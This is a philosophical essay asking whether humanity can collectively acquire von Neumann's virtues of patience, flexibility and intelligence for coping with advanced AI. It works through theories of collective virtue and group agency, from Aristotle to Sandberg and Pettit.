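# Can humanity collectively acquire the virtues needed to navigate advanced AI, and who is "we"?

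## Von Neumann's question and the meanings of "we"

Philosophers call a good character trait, such as patience or courage, a collective virtue when they attribute it to a group and not just to one person. Whether humanity can have such virtues, and can acquire them in time to cope with advanced AI, is a question for ethics and the theory of groups as much as for politics. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, and their successors. The mathematician John von Neumann had already asked in 1955 whether people could adjust to their own inventions fast enough, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay in the June issue of Fortune magazine. He answered that he could name only the human qualities required: patience, flexibility and intelligence. He did not explain what sort of thing these qualities are or who was supposed to have them.

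### The essay of 1955

Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, and in 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In its note on him, Fortune credited him with "constructive pessimism", which is a fair description of the essay.

Von Neumann argued that from the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial technology spread over ever more territory while political units grew and merged, and that this expansion absorbed the strains that new machines created. He called this room to expand a safety factor and thought the world had nearly used it up. In his explanation, biology and psychology largely fix the pace at which people react, decide and change their habits. Faster transport and communication therefore mainly let people run larger operations in the same time, rather than finish the same ones sooner. Economic, political and military units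 grew accordingly, but the size of the earth limits that growth.

Warfare reached the limit first. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and only Russia could absorb one. Von Neumann judged that after 1945 no country would be large enough. He called the world "undersized and underorganized" and expected existing nations to soon be as unstable in war as a state the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

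Von Neumann also expected cheap nuclear energy, automation and deliberate control of the climate within a few decades, and he noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. All these techniques were useful, but they could also be used for destruction, and their effects would cross borders. Measures in the Arctic, for example, might change the weather in temperate countries. He thought that the more useful a technique was, the more destabilising it could be. He did not think anyone could separate the benefits from the dangers, because both came from the same power over nature.

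That is why von Neumann dismissed bans as a "pseudosolution". The sciences are so entangled that suppressing one dangerous branch would in the long run mean suppressing all technical progress. Governments had kept military research separate from open research for perhaps five years at a time, but a ban would have to last. It would also have to hold everywhere, since any country that broke it would gain on those that kept it. But an authority able to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels, so it could hardly be used to settle them. He thought the most important objection was that such restraint ran against the whole ethos of industrial civilisation, which even the recent wars had not shaken.

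Von Neumann granted that abolishing war would be better and that people all over the world wanted it. But the revulsion that followed the First World War had given way within twenty years under a serious political crisis, and he doubted that fear would be more dependable the next time. He thought people would instead have to make "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", day by day or year by year. No arrangement would make progress safe automatically. The world would need new political forms, but nobody could design them in advance, because most first guesses about how technology changes politics turn out wrong. He took some comfort from the species having come through similar tests before, and he closed with the three qualities.

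The essay's ending is odd for such a tight argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of von Neumann, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the essay's clarity to that of a mathematical proof, then remarked that its last line sounds like a supremely clever man admitting he is unsure what to do.

The historian David Nirenberg reviewed the same biography in *The Nation* ("The World John von Neumann Built," 2022). He asked what these human qualities are, what is human about them, and how they would help anyone arrive at the political forms on which survival depends. Von Neumann never says, and Nirenberg traced the gap to von Neumann's way of thinking about people. The book on game theory that von Neumann wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 rests on axioms about preference: people can rank their options, they seek the most satisfaction available,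 and whoever prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. Real people waver, contradict themselves and misread their own desires. Nirenberg argued that von Neumann heightened the dangers he feared by hiding how far real people depart from these axioms. Nirenberg proposed building institutions in which mathematicians would have to reckon with history, literature and ethics.

Von Neumann has a partial reply. He did not describe the political forms of the future because, he said, such predictions usually fail. That reason does not apply to the qualities themselves, since explaining what patience is does not require a forecast.

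### What a virtue is

Philosophers since Aristotle have called qualities of this kind virtues. A virtue is a stable, acquired disposition to notice, judge and act well, for good reasons and not by luck. This definition condenses a longer account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), in which a virtue shapes what a person expects, values and feels as well as what she does. An honest person refrains from cheating because it would be dishonest, not because someone might catch her, and the same concern affects which friends she chooses and which stories she finds funny. It is therefore reckless to credit anyone with a virtue because of one act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing her reasons.

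On this pattern, patience is the disposition to wait or to invest for a later benefit when a nearer gain is tempting. Flexibility is the disposition to change plans and rules when circumstances or evidence change. Suppose a company has a new AI system ready in March but doesn't release it until September, and testers use the extra time to find a serious fault. Whether the company was patient still depends on the reason for the delay.

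Perhaps the law forbade an earlier release. Then the company obeyed a rule, but Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people who do what the law requires unwillingly, or in ignorance, are not just merely because they do it. Many philosophers who build their ethics on rules now also accept that someone has to see which features of a case matter before a rule can guide her. A rule that requires six months of testing gives little help to an engineer who finds, in the fifth month, a flaw the tests were never meant to catch.

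If the company waited only because a supplier sent the chips late, it was lucky. Aristotle made the same point about grammar. A man who produces a correct sentence by chance, or because somebody prompted him, is not thereby a grammarian. A patient company can also be unlucky. It may wait for excellent reasons and still release a system that does harm, since even a wise person is sometimes ignorant through no fault of her own.

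Skill is harder to tell apart from virtue, because people acquire both by practice. Aristotle held that a well-made object is good whatever its maker's motives, but that an act is fully just or temperate only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a firm character. He added that a craftsman who errs on purpose is better than one who errs unknowingly, whereas a person who acts against virtue on purpose is worse than one who does so unknowingly. For example, an engineer could show her command of a system by making it fail on purpose, but nobody shows patience by rushing on purpose.

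The philosopher Julia Annas sees more similarity between skills and virtues, according to a review of her book *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A practised tennis player and a practised honest person both act without stopping to deliberate, and both could explain afterwards why they did what they did. But while people can learn skills one at a time, Annas holds that they cannot acquire virtues this way, since each virtue needs the same practical intelligence to mature. If she is right, a society could not first acquire the patience von Neumann called for and then the intelligence.

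Aristotle thought that nobody has a virtue from birth. A stone thrown upward ten thousand times will not learn to rise, he wrote, but people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. He thought legislators make citizens good in the same way, by forming their habits. Von Neumann's hopeful remark that the species has a "congenital" ability to come through is hard to reconcile with this. An inborn ability is at most the raw material of a virtue, and somebody would still have to train it.

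### Intelligence and wisdom

Later writers on von Neumann's question have mostly kept "patience" and "flexibility" but usually replace "intelligence" with "wisdom". The distinction is old. Aristotle used "cleverness" for the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, good or bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also a goal worth achieving, so he concluded that no one can be practically wise without being good. In present-day terms, practical wisdom is good judgment about what to do in particular cases that no rule settles. It draws on experience of particular cases, which takes years to build up, and Aristotle observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians without having any practical wisdom.

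Von Neumann, who published his first mathematical paper at seventeen, is himself an uncomfortable example. After the war he urged an immediate nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Astral Codex Ten reconstructs his reasoning from his theory of games. In the late 1940s neither side could have struck back after a first strike, so whoever struck first would win. A rational Soviet leadership would therefore strike as soon as it had the bomb, so the United States should strike before then. The reasoning is valid, but the attack proved unnecessary, because it was possible to build forces that could retaliate and the Soviet leaders did not behave like players in a game-theoretic model. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote in an obituary that von Neumann had perhaps been inclined to take too exclusively rational a view of historical events.

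Von Neumann had reason to be afraid, having watched totalitarian movements wreck the Europe of his youth, so this was not plain stupidity or indifference. But he misjudged the specifics, and being cleverer in the same way might not have helped.

Von Neumann's 1955 essay is closer to Aristotle than its vocabulary suggests. He thought that whatever safety was possible depended on "day-to-day judgment" in a situation for which no recipe exists, which is close to a definition of practical wisdom. But his word "intelligence" doesn't cover the choice of goals, so a group could be patient, flexible and highly intelligent while pursuing something monstrous.

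### Four senses of "we"

Von Neumann's "we" refers to different groups over the course of the essay. When he writes that "we are running out of room", he means everybody alive. The "we" who must learn to run nuclear reactions on a smaller site than a star are scientists and engineers. The "we" who can specify only three qualities is von Neumann himself, perhaps with his readers. The "we" who must make adjustments "with the necessary speed" might be the species, the governments of the day, or the two superpowers. He seems to have noticed the difficulty when he says that the wish to abolish war is worldwide "at least in individuals", since what nations do can differ from what individuals want. Even the phrase "human qualities" could refer to qualities of individual human beings or of humanity as a whole.

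The AI system from the earlier example was ready in March and came out in September. Someone who lived through those months says afterwards, "We were patient." Her words could describe at least four different histories.

She may mean that each of us was patient, separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* includes the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's point that a sentence such as "we went to college" has two readings. It can report one thing that several people did together, or several things that they did independently. On the independent reading, every engineer on the project felt the pull of an early launch and chose to go on testing his own part. None of them needed to know what the others were doing, and knowing would not have turned their separate choices into a common one. *Collective Intentionality* (2013), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example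 of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Each may know of the other's plan, and either can truthfully say "we intend to visit the Taj Mahal", but they do not intend to go together. Patience in this history is an ordinary virtue of ordinary people, and "we" refers to each of them. An investigator would check the claim by examining the engineers one by one, and a single reckless engineer would make it an exaggeration.

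Or nobody was patient, and separate delays added up to six months. The chips came late, two engineers left for a competitor, a customer haggled over the contract and the lawyers were slow, all acting for their own reasons. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, describes coffee drinkers whose separate cups together strain the water supply in coffee-growing regions. The drinkers cause this between them, but they are not engaged in a shared activity. Such combined effects can also be benign, and people can even expect them to be. John Searle imagined a class of business graduates who have read Adam Smith on the invisible hand and who each set out to get rich, believing that this is their way of helping humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents this as a case in which people believe they are contributing to a common good but do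 not act together.

If the September release came about like this, "we were patient" is false, even if the delay was welcome. We waited only as passengers wait for a late train. Conversely, every person on the project might be patient by character, and the system might still be released too early because each team assumed another was doing the slow checks.

In a third history, some of us act jointly. The leading engineers at five companies agree that nobody will release a system of this kind until outside testers have finished with it. Each does her part and adjusts to the others. They set up no organisation, and the arrangement lapses in September. This is joint action, in which people do something together on a shared plan without forming a lasting group agent. In Searle's example, people in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. The same people could make the same movements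 as dancers in an outdoor performance, but only then would they be acting together. Likewise, six months without a release at the five companies would look much the same from outside whether the engineers had made an agreement or had each hesitated alone.

Philosophers disagree about what joint action requires. Michael Bratman's account requires each participant to intend the joint activity and to intend that everyone's detailed plans fit together. Two people who both mean to paint the house, one of them all green and the other all purple, do not yet share an intention to paint it. Margaret Gilbert requires each person to openly express a readiness for joint commitment, after which nobody may withdraw without the others' agreement. Salomone-Sehr requires much less, only that people's activities follow a common plan, partly because of that plan. On this account, self-absorbed dancers who each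 attend only to their own steps under a domineering choreographer perform together, but two strangers who happen to clean the same beach on the same day do not act together. The choice between these accounts affects what the engineers owe one another. An engineer who slipped out of the agreement in June would, on Gilbert's account, have broken a commitment she had no right to end alone. On Salomone-Sehr's account, people could take part in the delay without wanting it, and perhaps without knowing there was a plan.

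The participants need not share their reasons either. Legislators from rival parties pass laws together from motives that they find unacceptable in each other. One engineer may have waited for fear of an accident, and another to gain time to catch up with a competitor. "We were patient" then means only that we kept to a plan of waiting, whether or not any of us did so for the reasons a patient person would have. The "we" covers only the parties to the plan, so it excludes members of the public who were fortunate enough to benefit from it.

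Finally, an organised body may have made the decision in our name, as when the company's board votes to postpone the release or a national regulator orders the company to hold it back. Such a body may be a group agent, a group organised so that it can form its own goals and beliefs and act on them in varied circumstances, though philosophers disagree about how demanding the criteria should be. Shussett's *Group Agency* lists the usual features of what the literature calls corporate groups: they have a structure and a way of making decisions, they remain the same group when members come and go, and they often authorise a few members to act for the rest. If a board member resigned in April and a successor took her seat, the decision to wait until September would still be the same board's decision.

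Such a body may act in the name of people who do not share its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a graduate student in the United States during the space race. The government funds physics in order to beat the Soviet Union. The student takes the money and works on rockets, but he thinks about his career and his mortgage. He advances his country's aim without sharing it. A citizen who says "we were patient" about her regulator's delay may be in a similar position, because she may have opposed the decision or never heard of it. If regulators can have virtues at all, her sentence could be true even if she and most of her neighbours would have released the system in March, and false even if all of them were patient people. The delay until September would not by itself show that the regulator was patient. One would also have to know how it had treated other systems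 when waiting had serious drawbacks, and what reasons it had acted on.

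## The case that humanity has a character of its own

People call companies greedy and regulators cautious, and a few philosophers apply such words to humanity as a whole. If they are right, the "we" who must be patient could be a single agent with its own character, as well as billions of individuals with theirs.

### The adolescent species

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He compared the species to an adolescent who is gaining strength but is still immature. Ord's essay *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020) develops the comparison. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and a typical species lasts about a million years, so on the scale of an eighty-year life humanity is sixteen. Ord equates a four-year election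 cycle to about four hours (nearer three on that scale), so a visionary who plans three elections ahead is thinking about the next half day. He thinks humanity is behaving like an impatient and imprudent teenager who gambles his remaining decades for the sake of the next few hours, at a time when it has, by his estimate, about a one in six chance of bringing about its own end within the century. He calls such large-scale traits civilizational virtues and vices, and he credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with the idea that humanity became powerful faster than it became wise.

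The image is less firm than the arithmetic makes it seem. In the opening pages of his book, Ord places present-day humanity in its "earliest infancy", because there he measures its age against the hundreds of millions of years the earth will stay habitable. Since nobody calls an infant imprudent, humanity's age cannot show that it is reckless. The argument has to rest on the gap between humanity's power and its judgment, which would be just as alarming in a middle-aged species.

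In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the same image in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In the passages Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed, he expects a turbulent "rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species". But he doubts the maturity of "our social, political, and technological systems". This complaint differs from Ord's, because courts, parliaments and safety tests can all be immature without any single agent being young.

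Ord means something more literal. He proposes to look at humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time". *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Ord dedicates *The Precipice* just as broadly, to the hundred billion people who came before, the seven billion then alive and the trillions who may follow.

Including future people changes what humanity is guilty of. If the present generation endangers later ones for its own convenience, it wrongs other people and its failing is injustice, but if all the generations make up one agent, the same conduct is a kind of self-harm and the failing is imprudence. The unborn cannot act yet, but that need not exclude them from the agent. An adolescent's older self cannot act yet either, and he will have to live with the results of what the adolescent does. Ord also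 offers some evidence that the generations belong together. Early humans were unremarkable individually, and they became powerful because parents passed small innovations on to their children for about 200,000 years.

Ord writes that one could give civilizational virtues "a fundamental moral significance" or treat them as a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses and suggesting remedies, but he does not say which he intends. On the diagnostic reading, "humanity is impatient" is like the remark that an economy is overheating. One can say this without believing that humanity has a character, and it is worth saying if it points people to a remedy they would otherwise miss. On the more ambitious reading, humanity's impatience is a moral failing in addition to the failings of particular people. That reading needs a theory of how a group can have a virtue.

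Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, has made the most sustained attempt to show that humanity has a character of its own. He begins by separating the claim that Romans are virtuous from the claim that Rome expands in a virtuous way. The second claim is about what Rome did as a whole, so it could be true even if individual Romans were not virtuous.

### How a group could have a virtue

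The simplest view is that a group is patient when most of its members are. Philosophers call this a summative account. On a non-summative account, a group's virtue depends at least partly on features that exist only because the group exists.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009), argues against the simple view with the example of an amateur dramatics society. The members of its committee are local residents who resent losing their parking places every Thursday evening, and as residents none of them would be sorry if the society folded. Yet as committee members they work wholeheartedly for its survival. Asking them how they feel in private would not reveal the committee's devotion, because they have it only when they act as committee members.

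Fricker builds her own account on Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. A group has a virtue when its members jointly commit themselves to a good end, each knowing that the others do, and the group then reliably achieves that end. For a virtue of motive, such as compassion, they must commit to the end because it is good. For a virtue of skill, such as vigilance, they need only commit to the end and reliably achieve it. Four soldiers on night watch who each face a different point of the compass make up a vigilant watch, even if they do it only out of training. Some members may be what Fricker calls passengers, who go along with a commitment they have no personal interest in, or stowaways, who do not even go along. If an appointments committee contains a stowaway, Fricker holds that strictly speaking only the remaining members have the virtue, not the committee.

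This is a hard condition for humanity to meet. Whatever the commitment, some of the world's several billion people will not have joined it, and most have never heard of the commitments others might make on humanity's behalf. At best, then, part of humanity could be patient in Fricker's sense. Sandberg recognizes this problem and insists that a collective subject can exist without an explicit agreement, because otherwise human civilization, which nobody is free to opt out of, could not be one.

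In *Collective Virtue* (2016), T. Ryan Byerly and Meghan Byerly try to explain group virtue without appealing to commitments. They argue that a researcher can commit himself to caution and then show no interest in being cautious. They start from Aristotle's view that a virtue is a disposition, and they offer two formulas. On the first, a group has a virtue to the extent that the group is disposed to behave in ways characteristic of that virtue in appropriate circumstances. The second is for readers who suspect that the first assumes a group mind. On this version, the group's members must be disposed, as members, to behave in those ways. On both formulas virtue comes in degrees, so a group can be somewhat patient.

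Neither formula includes success. The Byerlys ask us to imagine a fragile glass and a magician who casts a spell to protect it each time it falls. The glass never breaks, but it is still fragile. A reckless group might have an excellent record for a similar reason, so humanity's survival through several decades with nuclear weapons may not show that it is prudent.

The Byerlys also argue that a group's traits explain things that facts about its members do not. Suppose a cautious research team declines to announce a discovery because the evidence is thin. The team would still have held back if one of its researchers had been replaced the month before, but it might well have gone ahead if it had not been cautious. So the team's caution explains the decision better than the presence of those particular people does. This argument suits humanity well because nearly all of its members die within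 a century, so any lasting character it has must survive their replacement.

Donald Beggs gives the third account in a 2003 article on group moral virtue, which Cordell (2017) sets out in detail in *Group Virtues*. Beggs counts a group as a moral agent only if it has procedures for deliberating and deciding, and its members feel solidarity, meaning that they take an interest in what happens to one another. Such a group can acquire virtues by building up practices, much as a person acquires them by habit. Beggs imagines a quilting group of elderly middle-class women who raise money for charity. Partly because they have seen celebrities wearing red ribbons on Oscar night, they decide it would be more satisfying to help people unlike themselves, and they give the proceeds to people with AIDS in the inner city. They do it again, and it becomes normal. In Beggs's view, the group now has the virtue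 of radical tolerance, although none of the women does.

### A market that looks patient

Suppose a city gets its bread through a grain exchange. After a poor harvest, traders expect high prices in spring, so in October they pay more for grain than bakers do. Each trader wants a quick profit and sells to another within a week, while the grain itself stays in a warehouse until March, when the city badly needs it. This happens after every poor harvest. The exchange does what a patient steward would do, although none of the traders is patient or cares who goes hungry in March. *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them* (Astola, Bland and Alfano, 2024) discusses such cases, in which individual vices serve a group well, and the reverse, in which individual virtues harm it.

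Fricker would deny that the exchange is patient. She imagines a debating society of bigots whose prejudices happen to cancel out, so its debates are neutral overall. A jury might reach a fair verdict the same way, but she thinks it would deserve no credit and have only a "shadow" version of the virtue, because none of its members is sensitive to the demands of fairness. The traders likewise made no commitment to keep the city fed.

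Sandberg concludes that a market fails the Byerlys' test. He is clearly right about their second formula, which requires the traders themselves to be disposed to wait when they act as traders, because they sell within the week. He is probably right about the first formula too. The exchange as a whole is disposed to hold grain back after a bad harvest, so by that formula it looks patient if only outward behaviour matters. But the Byerlys also count beliefs and things done with a particular intention as behaviour, and the exchange has no intention of waiting for March.

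Sandberg thinks a market passes Beggs's test, because Beggs looks for steady good behaviour in the group and disregards its members' motives. Cordell's fuller description of Beggs's theory makes this doubtful. Traders competing for the same sack of grain feel no solidarity, and they have no procedure for deciding together to save grain. The exchange therefore doesn't meet Beggs's conditions for being a moral agent, so it has no character that could include patience.

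The market may therefore not count as patient on any of the three accounts, and the accounts give different answers only if the traders change their ways. Suppose the traders form a cooperative, look after one another's families, and vote each autumn to keep back a third of the crop. They began keeping this reserve because of a tax rule that the government has since abolished, and they continue out of custom. Beggs could now call the cooperative patient even if no member is. Fricker would ask whether the members had committed themselves to the reserve because it protects people in spring. If they only vote as they always have, she could credit them with at most a collective skill. The Byerlys would ask what the members are disposed to do in a year when selling early is unusually tempting.

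In *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, Baddorf and McKay (2024) agree with Fricker about a jury whose biases balance by luck. But if a legal system reliably picks jurors whose biases will balance, they see a virtue, though it may belong to the legal system rather than the jury. A city government that set up the grain exchange so that supplies would last until spring might deserve similar credit. Much of what has gone well in human history happened without anyone planning it, as when the grain lasted until March, and none of that is evidence of good character. The institutions that people built on purpose so that self-interest would turn out well for everyone are better evidence.

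### Whether the virtue belongs to the group

Sean Cordell doubts that any of these accounts identifies a virtue that belongs to the group itself. He accepts Fricker's point that the drama committee's devotion is not the sum of what its members want as private residents. But he says this is the only comparison she makes, and the devotion may well be the sum of what each of them wants as a committee member. A relay runner cannot set out to win a relay unless teams and races exist, but her determination to win is still her own.

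Cordell objects that Beggs leaves out reflection. A tolerant person can notice that tolerance is valuable and try to become more tolerant, and Cordell thinks some capacity of this kind is part of having a virtue. The quilting group never considers the value of tolerance, because it could do so only through its members, and none of them does. A defender of Beggs could reply, with the philosopher Julia Driver, that a virtue is simply a trait that tends to have good effects. But then the group need not be an agent. Outsiders could arrange its procedures so that it did good, and it would be admirable only in the way a well-designed machine is. Cordell would rather talk separately about good structures and the virtues that people need as members of a group.

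Baddorf and McKay dispute both halves of this argument. They hold that a group has a virtue when it has a fairly stable and broad disposition that resembles an individual virtue in what it does and what it is directed at. A government's official stance on immigration, for example, has much the same content as a person's beliefs about immigration, though no group mind believes it. They place such traits on a scale from the sharpness of a knife to the full virtue of a reflective person, and they think groups come close enough to the upper end, partly because some members can reflect on the group's behalf. The 2021 article *Do Collective Epistemic Virtues have to be Scaled-Up Individual Virtues?* questions whether a group's virtues need to resemble a person's at all.

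The suggestion about members who reflect for the group is persuasive for a company whose board reviews its conduct every year, but less so for humanity, which has no board. Cordell's own proposal is also hard to apply to humanity, since hardly anyone has a role as a member of humanity the way people have roles on committees.

Group vice may be easier to establish. Baddorf and McKay borrow an example from the philosopher Kendy Hess about a company called ACME, whose employees all care about the environment. ACME decides to make steel additives. One employee picks a plan, and others revise it in turn to cut costs, improve efficiency, protect workers from exposure and use chemicals that are easier to buy. Every change is sensible, but the finished production line pollutes a river. It is natural to call ACME careless, even though none of its employees are. Cordell could correctly reply that the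 fault lies in ACME's procedures, but "careless" also implies that ACME is likely to do something similar on its next project, because it has no reliable way of noticing such effects. A careless company doesn't have to cause harm every time, just as careless drivers usually arrive safely.

Ord makes this kind of complaint about humanity. Nobody wants a ruined climate, and no one person could bring it about. If humanity has no dependable way of noticing and stopping such things, it is careless in roughly the way ACME is, and its survival so far is weak evidence to the contrary. Cordell warns that asking whether a group is sexist can distract people from who wrote the sexist rules, who maintains them and who tolerates them, and the same warning applies to questions about humanity's character.

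### Sandberg's case for humanity

Sandberg defines a civilization as a cohesive social structure, highly coordinated across time and space, that changes its environment in an organised way and for lasting reasons. He thinks there is probably already a single global civilization, but admits that people could dispute whether it is coordinated enough to count. A civilizational virtue is then an acquired trait of a civilization that either leads to good results or is valuable for its own sake. Because the trait is acquired, a civilization can lose it or fail to learn it.

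Like the philosophers of group virtue, Sandberg wants the good behaviour to come about for the right reasons. His example is how human civilization became greener. Individual scientists noticed environmental risks, activists and intellectuals made them a public concern, and national and international bodies deliberated and responded with laws, treaties and money. The response grew out of what people had jointly come to understand, and it left behind institutions that guide later action. This can count as acting for the right reasons even if civilization feels nothing and cannot suffer or be harmed apart from its members.

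Sandberg uses history to argue that humanity has a character, rather than just doing whatever any intelligent species would do in its place. Vikings wintered opportunistically in new places and then settled, whereas Greek cities planned their colonies in advance, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. He traces such differences to how heavily a society discounts future gains, how much risk it will tolerate and how it combines its members' contributions. If civilizations facing similar challenges have differed so much, the present global one could have turned out differently too. The comparison is weaker than it would be for a person, whom we can watch alongside others. There is only one humanity, so we have to compare it with its own past or with what it might have been.

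A more sweeping objection is that humanity has no choice in what it does. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade held that an individual man is a free agent but the species is "the offspring of necessity". Similarly, each molecule in a gas moves in a complicated way, but the collisions between molecules average out into a pressure and a temperature that obey simple laws, so a physicist can ignore the details. Sandberg calls this scale separation. If history worked the same way, humanity would deserve neither praise nor blame for where it ended up.

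Sandberg replies that history often lacks scale separation. An earthquake can begin when a single grain of crystal slips under strain and sets off its neighbours, and small events in human affairs can spread the same way. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that ideas change history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has had it. His example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where particular people argued for different ideas and chance played a fair part. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the dollar's place as the global reserve currency came out of that one meeting.

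This refutes Reade's claim, but it does not yet show that humanity chooses anything. Earthquakes are also hard to predict, and the earth's crust has no character. One could also say that the delegates at Bretton Woods made the choice, not humanity. Sandberg himself considers the opposite worry, that history might be too accidental and disordered for any virtue. He answers that people build institutions that reduce uncertainty and coordinate large numbers of people, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe. The case for humanity's character therefore rests mostly on its institutions, since the cascades show only that its course was not fixed.

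### Patience and the other candidates

Not every virtue can belong to a civilization. Sandberg rules out temperance, since a civilization feels no pleasures to moderate, and he sees little use for friendliness or wit in a civilization that has no others to talk to. His candidates include honesty, intellectual humility, caution and courage in the face of risk, care for the environment, and the responsible handling of technology. He cites the control of ozone-destroying chemicals as one precedent for the last of these. He also includes peace, but only if it comes about in the right way. A world kept peaceful by totalitarian rule, or by every state's fear of its neighbours' missiles, would not have the virtue.

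Patience is the candidate most directly relevant to von Neumann's question. Sandberg quotes the writer Stewart Brand, who observed that people thought ecological problems were unsolvable because nobody could solve them in a year or two, but that they can be solved with sustained effort over decades or even centuries. By Sandberg's definition, every civilization makes some long-range plans. A patient one makes them because it understands its situation, and it can restrain its own short-term impulses and those of its members. It does this through institutions, which can stop people from using up a resource too early and can start projects whose benefits will come only in the distant future.

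Patience of this sort differs in kind from individual patience. A person's patience, as Sandberg notes, is relative to her own lifespan. Someone who saves for thirty years expects to spend the money herself. In 1866 John Stuart Mill spoke in Parliament about leaving coal in the ground for later generations. People who did that would get nothing back, and might be worse off all their lives. A country of far-sighted savers could therefore burn all its coal within a century without anyone in it being impatient. A generation that put off a promising but dangerous technology could also lose by waiting, if some of its members died of diseases that the technology could have cured. So civilizational patience can conflict with the interests of everyone alive, and no amount of individual patience would produce it.

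Sandberg's general definition has a weakness that his account of patience avoids. If a civilizational virtue is whatever trait produces good outcomes, prudence cannot explain why humanity survived the nuclear age. Saying that it does would only mean that humanity survived because it had a trait that helps civilizations survive. The Byerlys make the same objection to Fricker, who treats reliable success as part of what a virtue is. If a research team counts as cautious partly because it reliably avoids error, its caution cannot explain why it avoids error. They instead define the virtue by what the team is like now, regardless of what happens later.

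Patience, as Sandberg describes it, passes this test. An observer can check whether a civilization's institutions restrain short-term impulses, and whether it adjusts its plans to what it knows, without waiting to see if it survives. A patient civilization could still be destroyed by an unforeseen asteroid, and an impatient one could survive for centuries by luck. So "humanity survived because it was patient" would be a substantive claim that could be false.

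### How much of an agent humanity is now

Sandberg argues only that humanity could have virtues in principle. An autonomous agent must control its actions by reflecting on its reasons, and he says humanity "does not currently have much" of this ability. He blames the system of states, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls semi-anarchic because global governance is weak and nobody can reliably stop a determined actor. Sandberg grants that these conditions may make the world unfit for the virtues that would reduce its risks.

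Sandberg counters with cases in which countries did manage to act together, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. He also points out that people count as autonomous despite their conflicting impulses, so humanity would not have to be unanimous. Nor would it necessarily need what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A singleton might be good at reducing risk and still be thoroughly vicious. The agency Sandberg has in mind is close to the kind Christian List and Philip Pettit describe, which comes from the way individuals organise themselves and requires no mind above theirs. It would grow gradually as institutions improved, perhaps with help from AI.

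Humanity may need virtue sooner than it can acquire it. Some philosophers hope that humanity will one day pause for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future, usually once the worst dangers are past. Sandberg objects that virtue "is not just a luxury for leisure civilizations", because humanity needs it to get through the dangers. But the only route he describes is the gradual refinement of institutions and methods of coordination, which by his own account have taken centuries to reach their present state.

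## The case that humanity is not an agent

Many philosophers who accept that companies and states are agents deny that humanity is one yet, because it isn't organised to make decisions, though Sandberg thinks it may slowly be gaining autonomy. If these philosophers are right, humanity can't respond to a demand that it be patient. Either someone else would need to have von Neumann's three qualities, or people would first have to build an agent that could have them.

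### Five elements of group agency

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, contrasts a sunflower with a simple robot. The sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but it is not an agent, because it copes with only one kind of change. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table is an agent, even though it has a single goal, because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility, and many groups that act together lack it. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain and save a drowning child. One could guess from what the individuals are like how they would have acted if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child was on a crumbling cliff. But the way the group is organised doesn't settle the answer, because its members had a plan only for this rescue and no procedure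 for making others.

A group agent also needs its members to acquiesce. Bees do their parts automatically, but people must knowingly go along with what the group requires and accept that others will play their own roles. They need not do so willingly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still helps make up the company.

Members then need a stated position to go along with, and Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that an authorised voice can supply it. Suppose the members of a trading company accept one person as its spokesperson. When she announces that the company intends to wait until spring, she creates that intention rather than reporting it, because the members will act on her words. Few groups let one person dictate everything, so most have to construct a voice out of votes, committees and rules, which is harder than Hobbes supposed.

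Finally, a group agent can commit itself. A person who says she intends to wait, and then doesn't, has two possible excuses: she misread her own mind, or she changed it. A group can't claim to have misread its mind, because what it says determines what its mind is. It can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind by making a pledge, if it has enough to gain from others' trust. Companies do this when they sign contracts, and courts can hold them to it.

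Pettit counts companies and states as group agents. He does not discuss the United Nations or humanity, but his five elements are fairly easy to apply to them.

| | AI company | State | United Nations | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposive flexibility | Yes | Yes | Only where powerful members agree | No |
| Acquiescence of members | Yes | Yes, often unwilling | Yes, from member states | No |
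| Authorised voice | Board and chief executive | Government | Different organs for different matters | None |
| Constructed voice | Board votes and internal rules | Legislature, cabinet and courts | Votes, some subject to a veto | None |
| Capacity for commitment | Contracts and public promises | Laws and treaties | Mainly for its own conduct | None |

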